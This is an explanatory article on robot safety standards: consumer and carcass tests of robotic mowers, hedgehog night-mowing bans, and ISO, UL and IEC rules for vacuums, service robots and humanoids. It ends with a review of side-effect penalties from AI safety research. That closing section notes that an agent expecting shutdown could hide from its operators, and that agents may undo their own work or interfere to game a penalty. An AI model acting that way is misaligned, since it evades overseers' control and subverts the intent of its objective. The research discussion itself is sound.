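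Two later American recalls concerned fire. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) covers about 1,400 mowers whose batteries could overheat, and CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 charging stations that could short-circuit when damp. Neither recall involved blades, which is mildly reassuring about blade safety. But a recall usually requires an identifiable defect, and a mower that works as designed and still cuts a toddler's hand may never be recalled.

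### Consumer tests with artificial limbs

The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest has tested robotic mowers more severely than the standard requires. In its 2018 test, two of the eight mowers drove over dummy feet representing those of a crawling child, and the organisation took half a point off every mower's overall score on safety grounds. The Star reported that none did better than "satisfactory".

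Jungfer (2022), in *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*, an article for the Swiss retailer Galaxus, describes the next round in more detail. This time the sensors stopped the blades before any mower damaged the child's test foot. The testers also used a wooden stick, 4 cm thick and 55 cm long, as a child's "arm". Every mower cut it except the Einhell Freelexo, whose mowing was only "satisfactory".

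The stick can reach further under a low casing than the standard's artificial finger, which has a round plate that appears to stop it after about 8 cm. If the gap under the casing is 4.5 cm high and the blades begin 20 cm in from its edge, the finger stops 12 cm short of the blades, but the stick can reach them.

However, a stick is only a rough substitute for an arm. If it lay loose on the grass, it would have resisted the bumper less than a child's arm does, so some of the mowers that cut it might have turned away from a real arm. But at least one mower on sale in 2022, the Freelexo, could pass the test.

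By the third round, the older version of the European standard, which lacked the kneeling-child test, had been out of force for 18 months. Jungfer (2024), in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*, reported that seven of eight mowers met the European standard for children's feet. Stiftung Warentest also applied its own stricter tests and marked down all eight because they could injure a child's arms or feet.

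| Test | Child's foot | Child's arm or fingers | European rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Two of eight drove over a crawling child's feet | Not reported by model | Standing-child test published, older version still valid |
| 2022 | None of the mowers hurt it | Almost all cut the arm | Kneeling-child test published, older version still valid |
| 2024 | One of eight failed the European standard | All eight marked down for risk to arms or feet | Both child tests required |

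Mowers may have become safer for feet between 2018 and 2022, but too few were tested to be sure. If two of sixteen equally good mowers fail, both will be in the earlier group of eight about 23% of the time by chance. The single failure in 2024 might be due to non-compliance, a faulty sample, or an old design still on sale.

The arm results matter more. Seven of the mowers that lost marks in 2024 had met the European standard for feet, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. The standard would need a better model of a child's arm.

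### Running mowers into dead hedgehogs

The standard has no test for animals, so the evidence on them comes from biologists. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 mower models chosen to represent the European market. They used 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres and had no visible injuries, and sorted them into four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 g to adults of 900 g or more.

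Each model ran at one carcass from each class in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, and standing with its head towards the mower. That made 12 runs per model and 216 in all. In most runs, the mower started 3 m away on a flat, trimmed lawn, so that it was at full speed with its blades turning when the middle of its front reached the animal.

None of the mowers, including those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera, reacted before touching a hedgehog. In 36 runs, the mower passed over a young hedgehog without leaving a visible injury. Rasmussen and colleagues left these runs out of their comparison of the models. The other 180 runs ended as follows.

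| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mower nudged or flipped the carcass, then turned away | 107 | 59% |
| Mower drove onto the carcass without breaking the skin | 28 | 16% |
| Blades broke the skin | 45 | 25% |

The injuries in the last group ranged from punctures of about 1 cm to severed legs, disembowelment and a partial decapitation. The biologists thought any of them could have killed a live hedgehog if left untreated.

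In the middle group, the safety devices worked much as they should under the standard. The hedgehog raised the front of the mower, and the blades stopped before they broke the skin. But some mowers in the last group may also have complied. The standard allows the blades up to 2 seconds to stop, and a disc with three blades turning at 3,500 revolutions per minute initially sends a blade past a given point 175 times a second.

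### Which mowers did the damage

The average combines very different results from the 18 models. Seven never broke the skin, while two did so in at least 80% of the runs counted. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Blades | Runs counted | Drove onto the carcass | Broke the skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardena Sileno Life | Pivoting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 40 Live | Pivoting | 12 | 2 | 0 |
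| Stiga Autoclip 530 SG | Fixed | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Robomow RS635 PRO | Fixed | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| AL-KO Robolinho 1150 | Fixed | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Stihl iMow 422PC | Fixed | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 3000 | Pivoting | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The Stiga drove onto the hedgehog every time but broke the skin only twice, so most of the protection seems to have come from stopping the blades. Both Hondas had pivoting blades, but one never broke the skin and the other did in eight of its nine runs.

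Europe's safety standard covered all of these machines, but it evidently did not distinguish the safer ones from the more dangerous ones. Few of them would have had to pass the kneeling-child test. The biologists ran nearly all their trials in August 2020, and VDE Verlag's *DIN EN 50636-2-107 VDE 0700-107* (2020), the German edition that includes the test, came out that October. A casing built to protect a kneeling child may also protect an adult hedgehog, but these trials cannot show whether it does.

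Blade type made the largest difference. Pivoting blades fold away into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, while fixed blades stay exposed. Fixed blades broke the skin in 27 of 50 runs (54%) and pivoting blades in 18 of 130 (14%). Three models accounted for 15 of those 18 pivoting-blade injuries, so pivoting blades alone do not guarantee that a mower is safe.

Rasmussen and colleagues also found fewer injuries from mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects. There was one injury in 38 runs with the plate and 44 in 142 runs without it. The plate may well help, but all four models that had it were Husqvarna mowers, so its effect cannot be separated from the other ways Husqvarna's mowers differ.

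The paper's statistical tests treat the 180 runs as independent, but each of the 18 models was tested 9 to 12 times, and a mower with a stiff bumper will tend to fail repeatedly. The p-values are therefore too small. The difference between blade types still looks real when each model counts once. The best model with fixed blades broke the skin in 22% of its runs, while ten of the 13 models with pivoting blades did so in 10% or fewer.

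More surprisingly, mowers with a separate collision sensor broke the skin in 39% of runs, compared with 14% for mowers that detect a collision from the current in their wheel motors. Three models caused 23 of the 31 injuries among those with a separate sensor, and two of these models had fixed blades, so the difference probably reflects a few poor designs. The results do show that a separate sensor helps little if it takes a hard push to trigger.

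### Young hedgehogs

Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that none of the mowers could detect hedgehogs lighter than 200 g. One would expect this of a bumper, since a push of only about 2 N slides an animal that light along the ground.

The conclusion does not quite match the paper's counts. Ten of the Sileno Life's runs entered the comparison, but only nine of its runs involved heavier animals, so at least one young hedgehog must have received no more than a nudge or a flip, both of which count as detection under the paper's categories. The mismatch may come from how the biologists scored the runs, and it hardly changes the result.

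The 36 runs in which a mower passed over a young hedgehog are weak evidence that mowers are safe for small animals. The biologists had set every mower to its greatest cutting height to spare the grass, so the smallest animals fitted underneath the blades. An owner who likes a short lawn sets the blades lower, and a live animal might also raise its head into the blades.

### What carcasses, rescue records and cameras can show

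Carcass tests are good for comparing machines because every mower meets much the same body in the same position. They are less good for predicting injuries in gardens, since a live hedgehog may run away or curl up with tight muscles and raised spines. A hedgehog that runs could often outrun the mower, since hedgehogs can reach 50 m a minute and Husqvarna gave the biologists top speeds of 21 to 39 m a minute for its machines. But hedgehogs often respond to danger by curling up. Rasmussen and colleagues suggested watching how live hedgehogs react to mowers without working blades.

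Rescue-centre records cover live animals hurt in real gardens, but the person who treats a wound rarely saw what caused it. Garden trimmers and dogs also injure hedgehogs, and a cut may be days old when somebody finds the animal. A wound is much stronger evidence that a mower caused it if the owner found the hedgehog beside the machine or found blood on the blades.

The records can also miss many injuries. The Bavarian city of Ansbach's 2026 order, *Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern*, explains that injured hedgehogs usually crawl into hiding and that other animals often eat the dead ones. Rescue counts may be too low for this reason, or too high because people blame mowers for other wounds. Even with an accurate count, estimating the risk from an individual mower would require knowing how many mowers and hedgehogs are in the area.

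The number of injured hedgehogs depends on how often mowers encounter them and how often an encounter causes a wound. The carcass tests estimate only the second figure, and only for head-on collisions. Researchers could count encounters by filming lawns at night. Without that count, nobody can convert the 25% from the carcass tests into a number of injured hedgehogs, especially since the 18 models did not sell in equal numbers.

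### A crash test for hedgehogs

A laboratory that certifies mowers every week cannot depend on a supply of undamaged dead hedgehogs, so a routine test needs a dummy. The dummy has to weigh as much as a hedgehog and slide like one, or a bumper will respond to it differently. It also has to look like a hedgehog to a camera and perhaps be warm. The European standard's test cylinder is unsuitable because a mower tested with it gets no credit for a sensor that recognises warm, hedgehog-shaped objects.

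Ebner and colleagues describe two German efforts to prepare a hedgehog test for robotic mowers. The Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research is working on dummies with the technology magazine *c't*, and a Bavarian conservation association leads a federally funded project on mowers and garden wildlife that runs until 2027. In their motion, Ebner and colleagues call for making a certified hedgehog test a condition of sale by 2030, preferably by changing the European mower standard.

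Under the motion, mowers would recognise hedgehogs of every age on varied ground, steer around them and stop at once if contact is likely. This is far stricter than the present rule for a bump, and it would probably rule out mowers that rely on bumpers alone, given how those mowers performed with young hedgehogs.

According to Ebner and colleagues, five models in a German test in 2025 did not avoid hedgehogs reliably, but more recent tests found substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. The 2020 carcass results may therefore not describe the best mowers now on sale, but they remain relevant to the machines that people bought then and still use.

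Manufacturers have responded with new sensors and settings. One now sells a mower with an infrared hedgehog detector, according to the TechRadar headline *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter*. Others have given their mowers default settings that protect hedgehogs, according to the German motion. A setting that keeps the mower in its station at night works without detecting anything, but the owner can presumably change it in most cases.

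### Limits on night mowing

Hedgehogs are mostly active at dusk and at night, so several German authorities have restricted when mowers may run. The City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026) describes a ban, in place since April 2025, that applies from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise. The City of Schwerin bans mowing from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise, except on green roofs. Ebner and colleagues list Cologne, Leipzig, Göttingen and Munich among the other cities with bans, and ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reports that the district of Kassel followed in July 2026.

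Ansbach sets fixed hours for each month instead. In June, mowers must stop from 20:30 to 05:30, and in November from 16:00 to 08:00. The city bases its order on Germany's nature conservation law, which forbids injuring or killing specially protected animals, including hedgehogs. The prohibition protects each animal, so an owner cannot argue that one dead hedgehog makes no difference to the population. Fines can reach €50,000.

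Conservation law therefore gives hedgehogs much of the protection that EU machinery law does not. But the duty falls on the person who runs the mower, and the manufacturer can keep selling the same machine.

A night ban should prevent many encounters, and Rasmussen and colleagues thought daytime mowing might largely solve the problem. Some risk would remain because hedgehogs are sometimes active by day. None of these authorities has published a comparison of injuries before and after its ban, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

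Enforcement is another weakness. Ebner and colleagues argue that local authorities cannot check whether owners obey. They want manufacturers to block night mowing in the software of new machines from 2027, whatever the owner's settings, and to send free updates to suitable older machines by March 2027. Sports clubs' pitches would be exempt. Like the boundary rule in the mower standard, a software block would make the machine stop based on something it can measure reliably, here the time or the light.

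Ansbach exempts mowers that can detect animals and then stop or steer around them at a safe distance. The owner has to notify the city and send supporting documents such as data sheets. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to improve their sensors, but without a standard hedgehog test, the city has to rely largely on manufacturers' claims. The city believes that only a few mowers on the market qualify.

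Politicians disagree about whether to extend the bans. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Igel gegen Mähroboter* reports that the Ortenau district in south-west Germany was considering a local ban but hoped for a national one. The environment committee of Bavaria's state parliament recommended rejecting a motion for a national ban (Bavarian Landtag, *Bundesweites Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter*, 2026). Under a motion before the Austrian Parliament (2026), the government would draft national rules. According to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026), the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a ban in November 2026 and preferred public information and more natural gardens, but the cantonal parliament has the final decision.

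Night bans may also have a drawback for people, which Ansbach's order does not discuss. They move mowing into the hours when children are most likely to be on the lawn, and the consumer tests suggest that many mowers can still cut a child's arm. But an adult is also more likely to be awake and watching then. Ansbach's June hours leave 15 hours a day for mowing, so most families could run the mower while the children are at school or indoors.

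## The same rule in vacuum cleaners, service robots and humanoids

A robot vacuum cleaner moves around a room much as a mower moves around a lawn, but it can usually bump into a child's foot without hurting the child. A standing humanoid robot could injure the child by falling over after somebody switches it off. The safest response to contact therefore depends on what the machine can still do afterwards, including how much energy it can release with its power off.

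The table gives rough figures for three machines. The mower is the one from the earlier examples, and the humanoid's weight is spread evenly from head to foot.

| Machine | Energy of travel | Energy it can still release after its power goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, 3.5 kg, at 0.3 m/s | 0.16 J | 0.16 J, as it rolls to a halt |
| Mower, 12 kg, at 0.5 m/s | 1.5 J | About 35 J, nearly all of it in the blades |
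| Humanoid, 60 kg and 1.6 m tall, at 0.5 m/s | 7.5 J | About 480 J, nearly all of it from falling |

Cutting the power makes a vacuum cleaner harmless almost at once. A mower stays dangerous until its blades stop, so its standards limit how long that can take. A humanoid becomes more dangerous when it loses power.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

The international standard for vacuum cleaners, IEC 60335-2-2, originally covered machines that people push or carry. IEC (2006) added automatic battery-powered cleaners through an amendment. The seventh edition, IEC (2019), defines these cleaners as vacuum cleaners that operate "without human control" within a set perimeter, a programmed area or an area that the appliance controls itself. The eighth edition, IEC (2026), has since replaced it and follows a newer version of the general requirements for household appliances.

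Under the 2019 scope clause, the standard covers, as far as practicable, common hazards that "all persons in and around the home" encounter, but it generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance or people who cannot use it safely without supervision. The mower standard has no such exception in its scope, and it includes testing for children's feet.

The exception makes sense for a vacuum cleaner that an adult switches on and pushes. It suits a robot less well, because a scheduled robot may start while a toddler is sitting on the carpet and could run into the toddler even if the child isn't playing with it. The committee can be less strict here mainly because the likely injuries are minor. Even with a completely rigid casing, the vacuum cleaner in the table would hit the spring-backed plate from the mower test with a peak force of about 137 N, roughly half of what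 a mower may exert. Its rotating brush could still catch the hair of somebody lying on the floor, and an adult could trip over it.

The standard's five figures all concern hoses or the measurement of surface temperatures, which shows where the committee saw the main dangers. One of the 2019 changes clarified that a test for abnormal operation applies to cleaners with motor-driven brushes.

The 2019 edition also defines normal operation for an automatic cleaner, which sets the load for other tests. The cleaner runs on a specified carpet inside a frame 1.5 m square. Contact is part of ordinary work for this kind of machine. A robot 35 cm wide moving at 0.3 m/s crosses the frame in about four seconds, so it could hit the sides about 900 times an hour.

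American robot vacuums come under a different standard, UL 1017. *Standards Update Notice* (2025), from the testing and certification company Intertek, lists the main changes in the standard's latest edition, and none concerns detecting a person on the floor. They cover such things as cords, motor insulation and cleaners for fireplace ash. One change protects children from swallowing batteries by requiring compartments for replaceable coin cells in household appliances to meet a separate safety standard.

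### Service robots that have to touch people

Some robots have to touch people to do their job. A robot that helps a man out of a chair has to hold him, and if it stopped or backed away on contact, it would fail to help him up or would drop him.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such machines in ISO 13482. The first edition (ISO, 2014) covers three types of "personal care robots": mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. The robots' intended users may be of any age or capability, so the standard cannot leave out children or frail people as easily as the vacuum cleaner standard does.

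ISO (2024) circulated a draft second edition that covers service robots more broadly, in homes and at work. It excludes robot vacuums and mowers that have their own standards. The draft defines a new term, *allowed contact*, as any contact with the robot "that is permitted by the manufacturer". For example, a manufacturer might allow a robot's arm to support a person's elbow but not to hit the person.

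The definition gives the manufacturer considerable discretion but still requires a risk assessment. It also creates a practical problem, because the robot has to distinguish between the two kinds of contact. A bumper detects only that something has pressed it, but a robot that helps people stand has to determine whom it is touching, where, how hard and for what purpose, and some of that information has to come from software that may be wrong.

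The draft defines a *hazardous force* as one that creates an unacceptable risk. A laboratory cannot measure unacceptable risk directly, so someone has to translate it into a force limit in newtons. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for collisions. The introduction to the European edition, CEN's *EN ISO 13482:2014*, said later editions might give fuller figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. Ten years later, the draft still had a footnote telling designers to consider whether figures in two of the standards it cites suit elderly people and children. One of those standards covers how fast parts of the body approach a machine.

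A simple calculation shows why a single force limit would not work. A steady horizontal push tips over a person who does not step away when it reaches

F = mgb/h

where m is the person's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the feet, and h is the height of the push. For a 12 kg toddler with b = 6 cm, pushed at a height of 60 cm, the force is about 12 N. For a 75 kg adult with b = 12 cm, pushed at 1.2 m, it is about 74 N. The mower's limit of 130 N for a sustained push applies close to the ground and would be far too high for a robot arm at chest height.

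A service robot can also respond in more ways than a mower. The 2024 draft has separate clauses on stopping, speed, force, stability and the space in which the robot may operate. How reliable each safety control must be depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how likely the hazardous event is and whether the person could avoid it. A bedridden person cannot step aside, so a robot working at the bedside would need more reliable controls than the same robot delivering parcels to a healthy adult.

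### Testing contact and avoidance

ISO (2020) published a technical report on how to test robots against the 2014 standard. In the contact tests, a laboratory measures quantities related to injury in a collision, and separately checks whether the robot controls its force during intended and unintended contact. Annexes describe an artificial version of the tissue beneath the skin and a way to inspect substitute skin for damage. These tests come closer to measuring injury than the mower's rigid plate does, because the same force may bruise one part of the body and cut another.

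Other tests cover what happens before contact. The laboratory measures how far from an obstacle the robot stops, how it controls its speed nearby, and whether it stops in time for raised or sunken ground. It also tests object identification, which is listed under the reliability of the robot's autonomous decisions.

The laboratory may disable some functions for a test. In a collision test, for example, it may disconnect the obstacle sensor, because the robot would otherwise avoid the impact. The test then shows what the robot's body does when its sensors fail to detect a person, which guards against relying too heavily on one layer of protection.

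The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. That flexibility is hard to avoid when one document covers both a robot that fetches drinks and a robot that supports somebody's legs. But two manufacturers could test similar machines under quite different conditions, which would make their results hard to compare.

According to ISO, the methods had also not been broadly applied or evaluated by 2020, and too few facilities existed for formal comparisons in which several laboratories test the same item. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know how much a pass depends on the laboratory. The mower committee dealt with a small version of this problem when it specified the friction of the artificial foot's sole, but substitute skin has many more properties that could vary.

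### Robots classed by height and mass

The American and Canadian standard UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, it classes robots by height and mass, sets speed limits for each class, and includes requirements to detect and avoid objects. The mower standards, by contrast, still allow a machine that detects people only by bumping into them.

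Height and mass are sensible proxies for danger. Mass and speed together determine how hard a robot hits. Height affects which part of a person's body the robot reaches and how easily it topples, and mass times height largely determines how much energy it releases if it falls. A laboratory can also check both with a tape measure and a scale, long before it has to judge the software.

Under UL 3300, a robot with arms that grasp or slide objects must not entrap anyone. It must use lights or sounds to show when a person or object is in the area where it is about to work. It must also respond appropriately to unexpected behavior by people who are at greater risk because of their age or a physical or mental condition.

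A child might hug the robot, for instance. If the robot treats the hug as a collision and drives away, as a mower would, it could pull the child over. Standing still would be safer, unless the child's fingers are in a joint. "Respond appropriately" allows either response, but a laboratory needs to know which one to expect in each case.

UL 3300 has limits as a standard for homes. Its scope includes service robots for commercial use but excludes toys, robot vacuums and robots that treat, steady or move people in the home (UL, 2025). The standard would therefore not cover a robot that helps somebody out of bed.

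### Pets in the home-robot standards

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is better for pets than the mower standard is. Its scope covers domestic animals and property "where appropriate", and it calls them *safety-related objects*. The wording closely follows the EU's Machinery Directive, which the European edition supports.

The 2024 draft dropped this sentence and limited its scope "primarily to human safety". The new Machinery Regulation still protects domestic animals, and the draft has an annex that relates its requirements to that Regulation. If the final text keeps the narrower scope, a manufacturer probably could not use it to show that a robot is safe around a cat. The word "primarily" means the scope could arguably include animals, but a laboratory is unlikely to test for pets on that basis.

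In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was still current then.

The 2019 vacuum cleaner standard requires extra protection against electric shock and splashing water in vacuum cleaners that people use to groom animals. These rules do not protect a hamster in the path of a robot.

A robot vacuum is more of a nuisance than a danger to most pets. But a heavy legged robot could step on a cat, or trip over it and fall on a person, so protecting the cat would also protect people.

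### Why switching off a humanoid can hurt someone

Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A *category 0* stop cuts the power to its motors immediately. A *category 1* stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it. A *category 2* stop leaves the power on even after the machine has stopped. The choice hardly matters for a robot vacuum, because it stays in place on the floor with or without power.

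A humanoid standing on two legs needs motor power to make the constant small corrections that keep it balanced. A category 0 stop cuts that power. If the joints then go limp, the knees buckle and the body drops roughly where it stands. An object in free fall covers 80 cm in about 0.4 seconds, though friction in the joints would slow the robot somewhat. If brakes lock the joints instead, the robot may stand for a moment and then topple over with its body rigid.

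For a plank of height L pivoting at its feet, the top reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

The head of a robot 1.6 m tall would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h. If the robot was leaning by 5° and not yet moving when its joints locked, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. An alert adult might get out of the way in that time, but a toddler or a sleeping dog probably would not.

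Padding alone cannot limit the force of a falling humanoid to 260 N, the most that a mower may exert. Absorbing the fall's 470 J at that force would require the padding to compress by 1.8 m, more than the robot's height. Real robots bend and catch themselves, and not all the energy would go into a person, but a soft cover would still be far too thin. Halving the robot's weight would halve the energy, and so would crouching to half its height before it falls.

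The *safe state* of a machine is a condition in which it can remain without endangering anyone. A robot vacuum reaches it by switching off. A mower reaches it when its wheels and blades have stopped and its casing is on the ground. A humanoid needs power to reach it, for example by stopping its arms, moving its feet apart, lowering itself until it sits or kneels, and only then switching off its legs. This is a category 1 stop in which the robot has to keep its balance throughout.

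Even this sequence needs care around people. A robot that sits down moves into new floor space, and a child may be behind it. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water has to put the pan down or keep it level. If its hand has closed around somebody's wrist, the hand should open while the legs keep working. A single stop button may therefore have to send different commands to different parts of the body.

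The sequence also depends on equipment whose failure may have caused the stop. A flat or disconnected battery is the easiest failure to guard against. If the legs and computers need 1,000 W for three seconds, a backup supply has to deliver 3,000 J, about a twentieth of what a phone battery holds, but much faster than a phone battery could. A failed balance sensor or a frozen computer is harder to deal with, because the robot may have power but no way to use it safely. A second sensor or a simple backup controller can help, and a light body limits the harm if the backup fails too.

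False alarms are also more serious for a humanoid than for a mower. A mower that stops for a garden gnome may leave a strip of grass uncut, but a humanoid could fall each time it cut its power because its camera mistook a coat for a child. A gentle stop avoids most of these falls because the robot can stay standing while it checks what it saw.

### A balancing standard that stops at the front door

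ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. It covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines, and ISO's catalogue describes them as robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. The project had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026.

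The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, though a remotely controlled humanoid can fall as hard as an autonomous one.

Starting with workplaces is reasonable because a factory can train its staff and keep them at least a body's length away from a robot that might topple. A circle with a radius of 1.6 m covers about 8 square metres, the whole floor of a small kitchen, so a family that wanted to stay out of reach at home would have to leave the room whenever the robot came in.

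ISO 13482 does address some of the problem. The 2024 draft of its second edition has clauses on power failure or shutdown, instability after a collision, and stability control. ISO's 2020 test report also describes a dummy that replaces the rider in laboratory tests of self-balancing machines that carry people. But the draft removes the clauses on personal carriers, the type of home robot ISO developed that test for.

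The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) devotes 26 pages to stability, more than to any other subject except interaction between humans and robots. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to care. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists the lack of safety rules and technical standards among the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale use of humanoids. It adds that, until such standards exist, users bear the risk of injury and damage when these robots fall.

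A manufacturer can avoid most of the difficulty by putting the robot's arms and head on a wide, heavy base with wheels, although the robot then cannot climb stairs. If the base extends 25 cm in every direction and the centre of mass is 50 cm above the floor, the robot has to tilt by about 27° before it tips over. On a level floor it stays upright without power, so cutting the power is again a safe way to stop it, at least for the base.

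## Writing side-effect constraints for more general agents

A mower does one job and can hurt people in only a few ways, so a committee can write a rule for each. An AI agent that cleans offices or manages files can cause damage in far more ways, and its designers cannot list them all in advance. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this the problem of avoiding negative side effects. In their example, a robot learns from a *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour, which gives points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the vase does not affect the score. An objective that covers only one task gives no value to anything else, so an agent may do great damage to finish slightly faster.

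The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, much as a mower standard names a hazard and sets a limit. But an office contains many other things to protect, including sockets the robot could short-circuit and walls it could damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) warn in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that hand-written lists are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps.

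A general penalty for changing the environment would not need a list of specific harms. It might work because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good. The same penalty could also serve many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues did not expect such a penalty to replace testing or careful thought about how each system might fail.

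### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and each choice can go wrong in its own way.

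The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed how it fails in other cases by simulating a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt, which they call *interference*.

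An *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would still eat the sushi, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

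Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving a vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The baseline misses delayed effects unless the software forecasts what would happen later with and without the action. For example, a vase placed on a moving belt is still whole at the next step and may break only later.

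### Two ways to measure the difference

One measure of side effects is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty under this measure, so an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would receive no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

*Relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

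d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x in the model, and R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the *undiscounted* version for a predictable world, R is 1 if the agent can ever get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The *discounted* version multiplies by a factor slightly below 1 for each step needed to reach x, so distant states count for less. Because of the "max", the agent is penalized for losing options but not rewarded for gaining them.

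Turner and colleagues measure what the agent could still achieve, which they call *attainable utility*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which score goals other than the agent's task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could go on to earn after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's new reward is

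R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ plays the same role as β. Dividing by the total that the agent could earn after doing nothing keeps the penalty on a similar scale from one environment to another.

This formula penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could score higher on almost every goal by hiding from them, and a formula that penalized only losses would not penalize this. However, penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

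### A lawn with four states

A made-up lawn shows how these formulas work. A computer model describes the lawn with two variables, whether an animal is alive or dead and whether the grass is long or cut, which give four possible states. Cut grass grows back if the mower waits, but a dead animal cannot be revived. At the start, the animal is alive and the grass is long.

If the mower cuts the grass and misses the animal, it can still reach all four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 0. If it kills the animal, it can no longer reach the two states with a living animal, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Nobody had to specify in the model that mowing is fine and killing is bad to get these penalties.

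The result depends on the model having a variable for the animal. Without one, the model has only two states, long grass and cut grass, and the mower can still reach both after killing the animal. The penalty for killing it is then 0, however large β is.

Adding a flowerpot that the mower can break makes eight states. Killing the animal removes four of them and so does breaking the pot, so the penalty for each is 0.5. The penalties are equal because the formula considers only the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback, but this requires some of the work that the general penalty was meant to avoid.

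With several animals, every death halves the number of states the mower can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for the first death, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. After nine deaths, the penalty would do almost nothing to stop the mower from killing a tenth animal. Attainable utility avoids this if the designer writes one auxiliary goal for each animal's survival, because each death then adds the same penalty. But the designer then has to list whom to protect again.

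Discounting is also a problem because it makes slow recovery look like permanent loss. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step and assumes that running over the animal also cuts the grass.

| Event | No discount | Discounted, grass regrows in one step | Discounted, grass regrows in a week of one-minute steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mower cuts the grass | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Mower kills the animal | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

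In the last column, the penalty for ordinary mowing is half the penalty for killing the animal. A designer who lowered β until the mower would mow would also lower the penalty for killing the animal.

### Experiments in small and larger worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure in simple grid worlds, averaging 20 training runs for each. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent take away the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions that penalized moving the vase made the agent put it back on the belt. Simple reachability of the baseline failed the test that required moving a box. Any push brought the maximum penalty, so the agent took the short route, which jammed the box in a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline.

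These results make the penalties look slightly better than they are. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which the agent could not observe. A designer who had such a measure could put it in the reward function. The tests show that a good value of β exists in these worlds, but not that a designer could find it without that measure.

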